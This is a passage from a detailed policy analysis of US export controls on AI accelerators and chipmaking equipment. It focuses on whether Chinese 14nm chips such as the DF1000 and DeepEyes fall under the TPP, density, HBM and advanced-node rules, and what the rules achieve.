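A chip's TPP includes all the processing units in its package, so splitting a design into chiplets doesn't lower it. The density limits apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Other products, such as gaming cards, come under these two parts of the entry only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

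BIS added the density limits because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The density calculation includes only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors. Transistors made at 28nm are generally planar, meaning that the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. Those made at 16nm and 14nm are FinFETs, which are non-planar. The calculation therefore includes the area of a 14nm logic die, but not the area of a 28nm die or a DRAM die.

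Leaving planar silicon out of the die area closes a loophole. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,000 and a FinFET die of 800 square millimetres. Its density is 5, so part b applies. If all silicon counted, the maker could add 2,000 square millimetres of cheap planar 28nm silicon to the package and reduce the density to 1.4, below every limit.

A chip with only planar logic has a counted area of zero, so the density formula would divide by zero. The density limits presumably aren't meant for such a chip, but it would still be controlled if its TPP reached 4,800.

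Designs made at 14nm can stay under the density limits more easily because they spread their arithmetic over more silicon. The V100's density is about 2.5, compared with about 19 for the H100. But a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is restricted whatever its density, and reaching that level takes only 300 TFLOPS in a 16-bit format or 600 TOPS in an 8-bit one. Three V100-sized dies in one package could exceed the 16-bit figure, and Groq's single 14nm die exceeds the 8-bit figure.

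Nvidia designed the H20 around these limits. Its 148 TFLOPS in BF16 give a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its die is the size of the H100's, so its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. BIS nevertheless wrote to Nvidia in 2025 to require licences for the H20, so a chip that passes every published test can still be restricted.

An exporter needs a licence to sell China a chip that crosses a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused such licences for chips in part a until January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*) and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500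 gigabytes a second (PolicyRisk, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*). The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and sales to China can't exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The relaxed policy also covers only shipments from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to ship the same chips from other countries or transfer them within China, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out.

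The DF1000's claimed TPP of 8,320 and memory bandwidth of 6,400 gigabytes a second are also below both limits. The policy doesn't apply to it, since nobody would be exporting it from the United States. But BIS is now willing to consider allowing sales to China of chips with nearly twice the DF1000's arithmetic rate.

### Does a foundry have to presume that the chip is controlled?

A foundry can't always tell what a die is for, because customers may hide who they are and another company may later combine several dies in one package. In 2024, for example, TechInsights found that a Huawei accelerator contained a die TSMC had made for a different Chinese company.

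Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, belongs in part a of entry 3A090 and is for data centres. They can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the chip's performance.

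The original rule also lifted the presumption if the finished package held fewer than 30 billion transistors and a trusted foundry or packaging company outside China confirmed this. For chips without HBM, the limit rose to 35 billion starting in 2027 and 40 billion starting in 2029. The company could estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the process's transistor density and adding up the results.

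A 14nm package normally exceeds the limit of 30 billion transistors only if it contains more than one large die. A V100 has 21.1 billion transistors on one of the largest dies a manufacturer can print, and Groq's chip has about 26.8 billion. At the V100's density of 26 million transistors per square millimetre, the DF1000 would have about 49 billion on the lower estimate of its logic area and 88 billion on the higher one.

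Groq's chip also shows that transistor count is only a rough substitute for performance. It has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but its TPP exceeds 4,800. A low count removes the presumption without changing the chip's classification, so an exporter who knows the chip's performance would still need a licence to export it to China.

National Law Review reports that since November 2026, BIS has not let designers use the transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are located in China or many other countries. These designers generally need to be approved or authorised instead. Foundries and packaging companies need a licence to ship a chip in part a for a designer with neither status, whatever the destination. Authorised status is open only to companies from Taiwan and certain US partner countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this excludes Israeli designers,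 who need individual approval.

Some of the new conditions have not yet taken full effect. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approved status to 31 December. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

TSMC paused some shipments while it reviewed the November rule, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei Asia). A source warned that the effects would extend to chips for phones and cars. The presumption for 16nm and 14nm has existed since January 2025, although Tom's Hardware describes it as new. For a Chinese designer of a small chip, the important change is losing the easiest way to overcome the presumption.

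Intellifusion's 14nm DeepEyes chip is an extreme example. Its TPP of 384 is 8% of the main threshold, but if Intellifusion ordered the chip from TSMC, TSMC would have to presume that it was a data-centre accelerator. Using a Chinese foundry avoids this presumption in practice.

### Do the memory rules cover DRAM bonded to logic?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on HBM in December 2024, in part c of entry 3A090. They cover DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its package or stack, whether or not it is called HBM or follows an industry standard. According to the bureau, all the HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit.

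Bonded memory turns out to be close to the limit too. The DAMO Academy chip of 2022 reached 2.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. For the DF1000, dividing the claimed 6,400 gigabytes a second by the two estimates of its logic area gives

$$\frac{6{,}400}{3{,}400} \approx 1.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{6{,}400}{1{,}900} \approx 3.4$$

On bandwidth alone, therefore, the DF1000's DRAM could qualify as HBM even though the company advertises the chip as HBM-free.

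Part c excludes packages that combine HBM with logic if their main function is processing. BIS would therefore classify a finished DF1000 by its TPP, as it does an H100, which has five HBM stacks. HBM whose only attached logic is a controller die still counts as memory.

If Dongfang Suanxin bought the DRAM abroad, the control would matter at an earlier stage, and a South Korean supplier might need a licence. It is unclear how BIS would measure an uncut, unstacked DRAM wafer, because the definition refers to a finished package or stack.

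According to ifeng, the whole DF1000 supply chain is in China. If so, nobody exports the memory, and part c doesn't affect it, just as it doesn't affect the HBM that CXMT makes for Huawei.

### Do the equipment rules apply to the factory?

A supplier needs a licence to provide any item subject to the EAR if it knows that a Chinese facility producing "advanced-node" chips will use the item to make chips. After the changes of December 2024, "advanced-node" covered logic chips with non-planar transistors or made at 16/14nm or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM beyond certain limits (Holland & Knight, 2024). Some machines also need a licence for China whichever factory they are for. Blank Rome (2024) describes entries added in December 2024 for machines that can support advanced-node production but don't warrant the strictest controls.

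A 14nm logic line is an advanced-node facility under US rules. Another US regulation, which limits how much companies that accept American chip subsidies can expand in China, also treats 14nm as newer than "legacy" technology. It gives legacy factories more room to expand, and eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor* puts the boundary for logic at 28nm planar technology.

Suppliers to SMIC's 14nm line also have to satisfy the equipment rules of October 2022, so the milder licensing guidance in SMIC's Entity List entry doesn't exempt the line.

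These rules can't remove machines that SMIC already has. SMIC began volume production at 14nm in 2019, three years before the rules existed. The rules do affect expansion, spare parts and servicing, but enforcement depends on what the supplier knows. Many machines work equally well at 28nm and 14nm, so a factory might order them for 28nm and use them for 14nm. To limit this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires suppliers to treat two buildings as one facility if a warning sign suggests that they work together, unless BIS advises otherwise, according to its slides.

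The limits for DRAM could affect the DF1000 just as much. BIS changed them in December 2024 partly to keep up with three-dimensional stacking, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, and tightened them a month later in the foundry rule. DRAM is now advanced-node if it meets any one of these conditions:

- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres
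- more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 vertical connections through the silicon of each die

In November 2025, Wei described a chip with 18nm DRAM. A modern DRAM cell usually takes up about six times the square of the node's half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines. If 18nm is the half-pitch, the cell area is

$$6 \times (0.018\ \mu\text{m})^2 \approx 0.00194\ \mu\text{m}^2$$

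The limit in December 2024 was 0.0019, so this cell would have been just large enough to fall outside the definition, but it is well below the current limit. Only DRAM with a half-pitch of about 21nm or more has cells large enough to fall outside the definition now.

DAMO's chip used 25nm DRAM with 0.064 gigabits per square millimetre, so it falls outside the limits on cell size and density. A DF1000 with memory this old would need many layers to reach a useful capacity. It might still exceed the third limit, on vertical connections, because every layer needs them and Dongfang Suanxin claims ten times the usual number.

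A DRAM factory may therefore need licences for its equipment even if it makes no HBM. If CXMT supplied the DF1000's memory, it would face the same restrictions on new machines as it does for other advanced DRAM.

### Applying the test to four chips

The table treats each chip as if someone wanted to export it to China. The DF1000's area, density and transistor count are estimates, and its TPP assumes that the advertised speed is for dense computation.

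| | DeepEyes | V100 | Groq | DF1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Chinese | American | American | Chinese |
| Factory | in China | in Taiwan | in the US | in China |
| TPP | 384 | 2,000 | about 5,900 | 8,320 |
| Counted die area, mm² | not published | 815 | 725 | 1,900–3,400 |
| Performance density | not needed | 2.5 | 8.1 | 2.4–4.4 |
| Part of 3A090 | none | none | a | a |
| At or below 16/14nm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
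| Transistors, billions | not published | 21.1 | 26.8 | 49–88 |
| Finished chip counts as HBM | no | no | no | no |
| Chinese equipment rules for advanced nodes | apply | don't apply | don't apply | apply |

DeepEyes has a TPP below 1,600, where the density limits begin, so its unknown die area doesn't matter. Using the 64 TOPS in Intellifusion's later filing would raise its TPP only to 512. The V100 passes more narrowly, because its TPP is above 1,600 but its density is below the 3.2 at which part b would apply.

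A 14nm chip can clearly exceed the main threshold. Groq's chip does so with one die, and its density alone would also put it in part a. Its TPP would be only about 2,900 at its FP16 rate, but the EAR use the highest result from any number format. The DF1000 has a lower density but reaches a higher TPP by using more silicon.

If the DF1000's 520 TFLOPS figure assumed sparsity, its TPP would fall to 4,160. The estimates of its silicon area would also halve, so its performance density would stay between 2.4 and 4.4, and the chip would fall under part b instead. The H100 design scaled to 12nm would also fall under part b, with a TPP of about 3,500 and a performance density of 4.3.

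The bottom row of the table covers the factory, not the finished chip. American and Taiwanese factories can make advanced-node chips without being subject to the equipment rules for China. DeepEyes comes from a factory that is subject to those rules, even though the chip's performance is far below the limits on chip exports.

### The claim that an older node sidesteps sanctions

Tom's Hardware claimed in a 2024 headline that DeepEyes's older node "sidesteps US sanctions". Similar claims accompanied the DF1000 two years later. These claims treat the rules on chips, memory and equipment as one rule, as if a 14nm design avoided them all.

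The thresholds for advanced accelerators were never an obstacle for DeepEyes. A foreign company could usually sell a chip of the same speed to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence. Such a chip would probably come under 3A991.p, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists for chips of 8 TOPS or more. That entry has much lighter controls, although exports to listed companies or military users can still need a licence.

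The DF1000 avoids two restrictions for reasons that don't depend on its 14nm process. It is powerful enough to be restricted, but a Chinese company can buy it because the sale takes place in China, as it can Huawei's 7nm Ascends. Its memory avoids the HBM controls because the supplier is Chinese, and Chinese HBM would avoid them for the same reason.

The equipment rules are the only ones of the three in which the factory's node determines whether restrictions apply, and 14nm is restricted. A Chinese company could escape that part of the definition by moving back to 28nm planar logic, but it would need far more silicon for the same computing power. At 14nm, it can use machines Chinese factories already own. New foreign machines need licences if they are subject to the EAR, and Chinese suppliers would have to make substitutes for any that foreign companies can't sell.

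## Judging whether older-node chips defeat the restrictions

A Chinese company can get 14nm accelerators made at home, on machines the factory already owns. People who conclude that the restrictions no longer work are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. An older-node chip can do the work of a restricted chip.
2. Chinese factories can make enough of them.
3. The buyer can bear the power and other costs.
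4. The frontier doesn't move out of reach in the meantime.

Therefore, the restrictions fail.

All four premises have to be true for the same purpose, and the answers differ a lot between purposes:

| Purpose | Does the work | Enough chips | Bearable power and cost | Frontier stays within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models | perhaps, but unproven | for one cluster | yes, with state support | no |
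| Serving many users | probably, in decode | for part of the demand | probably | partly |
| Small models on local devices | yes | yes | yes | hardly matters |
| Camera surveillance | yes | yes | yes | hardly matters |
| Military use of frontier models | perhaps | more easily, if the state puts the military first | yes | no |

### Training the largest models

The first three premises are at least plausible for a single cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s. SMIC's 14nm line could apparently make enough DF1000s within a few months, and an operator with cheap electricity could afford to run them. However, nobody has published a training run on the chip.

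The fourth premise is the problem. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has been doubling every nine months, so a company that wants to keep its relative position needs 6.3 times as much computing power after two years. Dongfang Suanxin's roadmap seems to offer a way to keep up, because the DF3000, planned for 2028, should be nearly four times as fast as the DF1000. A customer would then need about 310,000 chips instead of 1.2 million.

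But if the DF3000 is also a 14nm chip, most of its extra speed has to come from extra silicon. The number of wafers per unit of computing power stays about the same, so the total number of wafers still grows 6.3-fold. The 14nm line would need between seven and sixteen months to supply that one cluster, compared with two and a half months at most for today's cluster. A company that stays at 14nm can't get part of its growth by fitting more transistors on each wafer, as it could by moving to a newer node.

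The planned chips are also years behind Nvidia's. ServerNews lists 8 PFLOPS in FP4 for the DF3000, due in 2028, while Nvidia's B300 reached 13.5 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag is shorter in memory bandwidth, where the DF3000 should reach 20 terabytes a second, slightly less than the 22 of Nvidia's Rubin, due in the second half of 2026.

### Serving many users

The argument for older nodes is stronger for decode, where memory bandwidth matters most. Suppose CXMT gave Dongfang Suanxin all the DRAM wafers it is expected to be using for HBM by the end of 2026. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia, a year's production of DF1000s would then equal about 1–2% of Nvidia's 2026 output in arithmetic, but 3–8% in memory bandwidth. That is still a small share, and Huawei would get no HBM from CXMT.

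Chinese companies seem to be short of computing power for serving users. After Zhipu released its GLM 4.7 model, it had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of the previous daily number, according to an essay from Asia Society, an American policy organisation. DeepSeek's service also slows down or fails regularly.

However, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, many of them in medium-sized data centres too unreliable to serve models at scale. China can have both a shortage and idle chips if the idle chips belong to companies that run them badly. In that case, poor management and software cause some of the shortage, and adding 14nm chips to the same data centres wouldn't relieve that part.

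### Local devices, surveillance and military use

All four premises are true for small models on local devices, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If DeepEyes succeeds, it would show that China can make cheap inference chips, which the thresholds for advanced accelerators were never meant to prevent.

A better version of this argument is that cheap chips matter because the economic benefits of AI will come from them. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo points out that China plans to integrate AI into 90% of the economy by 2030 and to prioritise practical uses over ever larger clusters. Chinese firms can then get "good enough" results from larger numbers of weaker chips. AI Frontiers similarly suggests that improving the most capable AI systems may matter less if most of the gains come from specialised products. If so, the restrictions could keep China behind at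 the frontier but do little to limit its economic gains from AI.

Camera surveillance doesn't need frontier hardware either. Intellifusion was selling it years before DeepEyes. A performance threshold high enough to exempt ordinary electronics can't stop camera surveillance, so the United States has to rely on measures against particular companies, such as the Entity List.

Military use is harder to judge because it covers very different tasks. A drone that recognises vehicles can use a small model on a 14nm chip. Planning cyberattacks or analysing large amounts of intelligence may take a frontier model, which would have the same training and serving requirements as a civilian one. But a government can give its armed forces priority access to chips, and a supply that is tiny compared with Nvidia's output could be enough for them.

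Triolo, a consultant and Asia Society fellow, says there is no evidence that any military uses an advanced generative model that would give it a decisive new capability. That is a fair challenge to people who justify the restrictions on military grounds, but it is weaker as evidence that no such use exists, since armed forces have good reasons to keep such use secret.

### The case for architecture and numbers

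Wei Shaojun, Ren Zhengfei and Jensen Huang all think China can make up for weaker chips, but they propose different ways of doing it.

Wei argues that a different architecture could make up for an older process. In a November 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he argued that China cannot get processes at 5nm or below and should therefore stop following the American route. He said a 14nm chip with stacked memory could offer performance "comparable to NVIDIA's 4 nm GPUs". He also said a computing centre built this way, capable of $10^{21}$ operations a second, would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture and cost 57% as much.

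The 85% energy saving Wei claimed isn't a saving over the Nvidia chips that his design is supposed to rival. At the 2 TFLOPS per watt he gave for the design, the centre's chips would draw 500 megawatts. H100s with the same peak rate would draw about 710 megawatts, so the saving is about 30%. For the saving to be 85%, the traditional design would have to deliver only 0.3 TFLOPS per watt, less than Nvidia's V100 did in 2017. Wei may have been comparing his design with a conventional chip on an old node, or using different number formats.

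If Wei was counting BF16 operations, the centre would also need about 1.9 million DF1000s, which would take SMIC's entire 14nm capacity between one and two years to make.

Tom's Hardware objected after the speech that there was no evidence such a chip existed or could be built. The DF1000's launch partly resolves that objection, but nobody outside the company has confirmed the chip's performance. Wei's own claims are more cautious than the "14nm≈4nm" slogan on his company's stand. He said in the speech that China had only about a seventh of America's computing power, and he told City News Service in July 2026 that the DF1000 was "an important step toward overcoming one of the key bottlenecks".

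Ren, Huawei's founder, puts more weight on the whole system. "Our single chips are still one generation behind the US," he told the *People's Daily* in June 2025, in an interview published in English in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025). But he said Huawei could "use mathematics to compensate for physics" and use clusters to compensate for single chips, and that stacking and clustering produce results that match the state of the art. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also warning against too much enthusiasm, at a time when observers in and outside China saw Huawei as proof that the country could succeed without Western technology.

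In June 2025, it was reasonable to describe Huawei as one generation behind Nvidia. Its best chip, the Ascend 910C, had nearly four fifths of an H100's arithmetic rate, and Nvidia had since moved on to Blackwell. But a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Its successor, the 950, relies much more on SMIC and has only about half an H100's rate because its dies are smaller, probably to improve yield. So the arithmetic rate of Huawei's best chip fell when the company had to depend more on Chinese factories. This drop, on a 7nm process, is some of the clearest evidence that the restrictions have had an effect.

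Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that "export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was because AI is a parallel computing problem, so a country with plenty of energy can use four or ten times as many chips. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes him as saying that the Chinese could "gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". He also said that Anthropic trained its Mythos model on a fairly ordinary amount of computing power, of a kind abundantly available in China.

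Huang is right that using more chips can make up for slower ones, though networks and failures limit how far this works. His range of four to ten times as many chips also fits the actual gap, since a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 in FP4. But matching Nvidia's output this way would take nearly seven Ascends for every B300, and Huawei makes about one chip for every four of Nvidia's. Huang said China has plenty of HBM2, an older type of memory, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026.

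These statements also reflect their speakers' interests. Schneider notes that Huang wants permission to sell chips to China and gains from describing Huawei as a powerful competitor, while Huawei and the Chinese government have reason to play down their strength to avoid tighter controls. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang "tries to have many things both ways" because he claims both that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China has all the chipmaking capacity it needs. Both claims can be true if China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which again depends on how many its factories can produce.

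### The case that the gap persists

Epoch AI bases its reply on total computing power, which is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips. Huawei trails Nvidia on both, and Nvidia can use every method Huawei is using to catch up, with the advantage of a denser process. Epoch AI expects the gap in speed per chip to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027, and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. It says the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive for Huawei to compete".

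CSIS concedes more to Huang. It estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but it doesn't consider these totals decisive, because China only has to gather enough chips in one place for one laboratory. CSIS thinks China could probably already match a 100,000-chip cluster, and might later match clusters of up to a million. Around 2030, however, training a single frontier model may take millions of chips, and a mixture of smuggled, modified and domestic ones may no longer be enough.

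One CSIS comparison may exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese computing capacity. It compares a Chinese target of 300 EFLOPS for a national computing network with 8,840 EFLOPS for five American companies, a ratio of about 30. The American figure assumes 4 PFLOPS for each H100, which is the 8-bit rate with sparsity. In dense BF16, the same chips would have about 2,200 EFLOPS and the ratio would be about seven. CSIS doesn't give the number format behind the Chinese target, so it's unclear which ratio is fairer.

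According to Asia Society's essay, Chinese laboratories have built competitive models with far less hardware, but there is "a world of difference between building a model and serving it to ...". By this reasoning, the controls can succeed even if Chinese models are excellent, because their makers can't offer them to enough customers at low prices.

Critics answer that the gap in chips has had little observable effect. Triolo asks, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that they didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. It attributes this to better memory management and training on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. CSIS also thinks China might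 make computing power less important by finding more efficient algorithms or by training across several data centres.

Epoch AI replies that better algorithms also help Nvidia and its customers. Because everyone gets the same benefit, that is a good answer if the concern is who is ahead, but a poor one if the concern is whether China reaches a certain capability at all. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s today and better methods reduce that to 10,000, about 19,000 DF1000s would be enough, however many chips American companies have by then.

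### Whether the controls speed up substitution

A third view is that the controls work for some years but give China a strong reason to build what it used to buy. According to Triolo, a Chinese factory that can't buy foreign machines becomes a place where domestic toolmakers can test and improve their own. Memory factories are especially useful because memory doesn't need the most advanced lithography, and toolmakers can later apply what they learn to logic chips.

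The controls also give Chinese labs a reason to help Huawei improve its CANN software, though Epoch AI reports that the labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

The DF1000 fits this view well. Dongfang Suanxin started in 2024, after the controls began, and Wei has said the company chose its design because access to advanced processes was restricted, according to TrendForce. Without the controls, a Chinese start-up would more likely have ordered a smaller chip from TSMC.

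Asia Society's essay replies that China has been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since 2014. In its account, the controls made Chinese firms use worse alternatives during a critical period. By its figures, SMIC's 5nm-class process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and has about a third of the yield.

According to AI Frontiers, without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With government support, it might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. This is speculative, and Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines but haven't caught up with TSMC. Still, SMIC would at least have had a much easier way to make dense chips than multi-patterning.

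Both sides can be right, because the controls have probably left China with fewer and worse AI chips, but better domestic chipmaking machines, than it would otherwise have. Whether the second effect eventually outweighs the first depends on how soon those machines can replace foreign ones at the most difficult steps. A 14nm accelerator is weak evidence on this question if it was made on imported machines from before 2022.

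### What Chinese models show

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Training computation at the frontier grows by a factor of four to five each year, so four months of growth is a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. Nvidia's 25-fold lead over Huawei in annual output corresponds to two years of growth or more. If a country's models depended only on the chips its companies make, China's would be much further behind.

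But Chinese laboratories haven't had to depend on Chinese chips. Of the 4.6 million accelerators that CSIS counted for China, 2.7 million were Nvidia chips adapted to comply with the export rules, and the other 1.9 million were Huawei Ascends. The Huawei figure looks too high next to Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025, and if it is, Nvidia's share was even larger. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

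The Ascend chips in the CSIS count all use 7nm-class processes, not 14nm, and TSMC made many of their dies. Epoch AI reports that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through a shell company.

DeepSeek's V4 model, which runs on Ascend chips, is better evidence for Chinese hardware. It shows that a leading Chinese laboratory can serve a large model without Nvidia chips, but not that Ascends can also train one. DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train a model on them, R2, failed. V4 also can't show how well a 14nm chip would do the same job. A useful test would be to train a large model on DF1000s and publish the number of chips and the length of the run.

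The models do provide some evidence about the controls on finished chips. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that these controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, though it thought larger American clusters might open a gap within a year or two. A lag of four months in May 2026 doesn't suggest that a large gap had opened. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's models might have been better, or available to more people, if he had been able to buy the chips he wanted.

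### Denial, delay and added cost

People who disagree about whether the restrictions have failed often have different aims in mind. A government can try to deny another country a capability, delay it or make it more expensive, and each aim fails under different conditions.

Denial fails as soon as the other country has the capability, however much it spent to get it. China has had the capability for camera surveillance and small local models for years. For frontier training, denial fails if a Chinese company trains a model as good as the best American models of the time on hardware that the restrictions were supposed to keep from it. Chinese models have come close enough to make this a serious possibility, but they were trained mostly on Nvidia chips. No 14nm cluster has trained such a model, and doing so would get harder every year as the frontier advances. Denying China any fixed level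 of computing power is less likely to last, because Chinese factories will probably reach that level eventually.

Restrictions meant to delay China fail if it gets the capability no later than it would have without them. The DF1000 is weak evidence of such a failure, because its makers launched it in 2026 with about half the arithmetic rate of a chip that Nvidia shipped in 2022.

The value of a few years' delay may depend on how quickly AI advances. Brookings cites a 2026 article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who argue that decisions about chip exports depend largely on whether one expects superintelligence soon. If it is close, a three-year lead could be decisive. If progress levels off first, China has time to catch up, and the restrictions may leave it with a stronger chip industry.

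The restrictions fail to raise costs if Chinese developers can get as much useful computation for their money as their competitors, in the quantities they want. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth per dollar. A DF1000 would match that bandwidth per dollar if it cost $32,000. For decode, then, the restrictions may be adding little to the price of chips. They still add to the cost of servers, power and software, and a good chip price helps less if the buyer has to wait for delivery.

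Huang also uses a commercial measure, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. According to Schneider, he has been saying that competition from Huawei cut that share from 95% to 50%, though data to confirm this are hard to find. Lost sales are a cost to Nvidia and the United States, but they would occur whether or not the restrictions slowed China's AI development.

Suppose Dongfang Suanxin delivered 190,000 working DF1000s to one customer in 2027. The restrictions would then have failed to deny China a cluster in the 100,000-H100 class, if they hadn't already failed because of smuggled chips. But xAI had a cluster of that size in 2024, so the restrictions might still have delayed a domestic Chinese equivalent by up to three years. The customer would also have paid for nearly twice as many servers and network connections as an equivalent H100 cluster needs.

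## Writing restrictions that account for older-node chips

A government that wants to delay such a cluster, or at least know about it, must decide what its rules should measure and where in the supply chain to apply them. Older nodes complicate both decisions because a company can compensate for a less advanced process by using more silicon.

### What to measure

The process node is the simplest thing to measure. A foundry knows which process it is running, so it can apply a node limit without finding out what a chip is for. But a 14nm limit treats DeepEyes the same as the DF1000, which has more than 20 times the TPP, and also covers many chips for phones and cars. A company could avoid the limit by moving back to 28nm. Nvidia's 28nm K40 has half as many transistors per square millimetre as the 12nm V100, so a 28nm version of the DF1000 would need about twice as much logic silicon. It would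 be clumsy and expensive, but a government buyer might accept it.

Measuring chip performance avoids this problem, since a TPP limit treats all nodes alike. Its weakness is that designers aim just below the limit and buyers make up the difference with more chips. TPP also undervalues chips for decode, where memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic. This table expresses each chip as a multiple of the H100:

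| Chip | By TPP | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes (bandwidth assumed) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| V100 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| DF1000 (claimed) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

A memory bandwidth limit of 2 terabytes a second would cover every chip in the table except DeepEyes and the V100. The limit should count only memory outside the logic die, because even ordinary processors read their on-die SRAM at terabytes a second. It should also count DRAM bonded to the logic, or it would not cover the DF1000. Groq's chip keeps everything in SRAM, so it would not exceed the bandwidth limit but would exceed a TPP limit. A rule therefore needs both.

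The last option is to add up the computing power at a site. This is the most relevant measure for frontier training, because 190,000 slow chips count the same as 100,000 fast ones. However, it requires knowing what is in the building, and an operator may split the work among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the US rule of November 2026 tries to account for such splitting by counting data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system, including over digital links.

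Operators can still rent capacity in many unconnected places. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of a working group on chip exports. Several members thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the limit might have to be ten times lower. That would cut the November rule's limit from the equivalent of about 760 H100s to about 76, which many universities and start-ups exceed. Cloud companies would also have to compare payment details and usage patterns across accounts to find customers working together, which would reduce everyone's privacy. Other members replied that frontier training is so much larger than ordinary work that a well-chosen limit could remain high.

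The best measure depends on what is being regulated. Process node is useful for regulating factories, where the chips don't exist yet. Total processing performance (TPP) and bandwidth suit sales of finished chips, and site totals suit data centres.

### Lithography machines and their servicing

Restrictions on chip factories can cover new machines or the upkeep of old ones. For 14nm, the obvious target is the immersion DUV machine, which prints finer lines by holding a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. China has no proven domestic equivalent for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

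The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales and servicing. The original bill would have banned exports of immersion DUV machines and certain etching machines to anywhere in China, and put all the factories of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei under strict licensing. A later amendment removed the etching machines from the ban.

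The bill covers older nodes in two ways. A version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) defines "advanced-node" chips by the export rules in force on 1 January 2026, a definition that includes SMIC's 14nm line. The countrywide controls go further, because they cover a machine whatever chips it will make. Rep. Baumgartner's office said in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* that they would apply to tools "for advanced and legacy chips".

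The House version would give US agencies 90 days to list the most important machines and factories, and negotiations with allies would start at once. If allies hadn't adopted equivalent controls after 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' machines. It could claim authority over any foreign machine with even a trace of controlled American content. Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt from the countrywide controls. The Senate version would give allies 150 days, with an extension of up to 90, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

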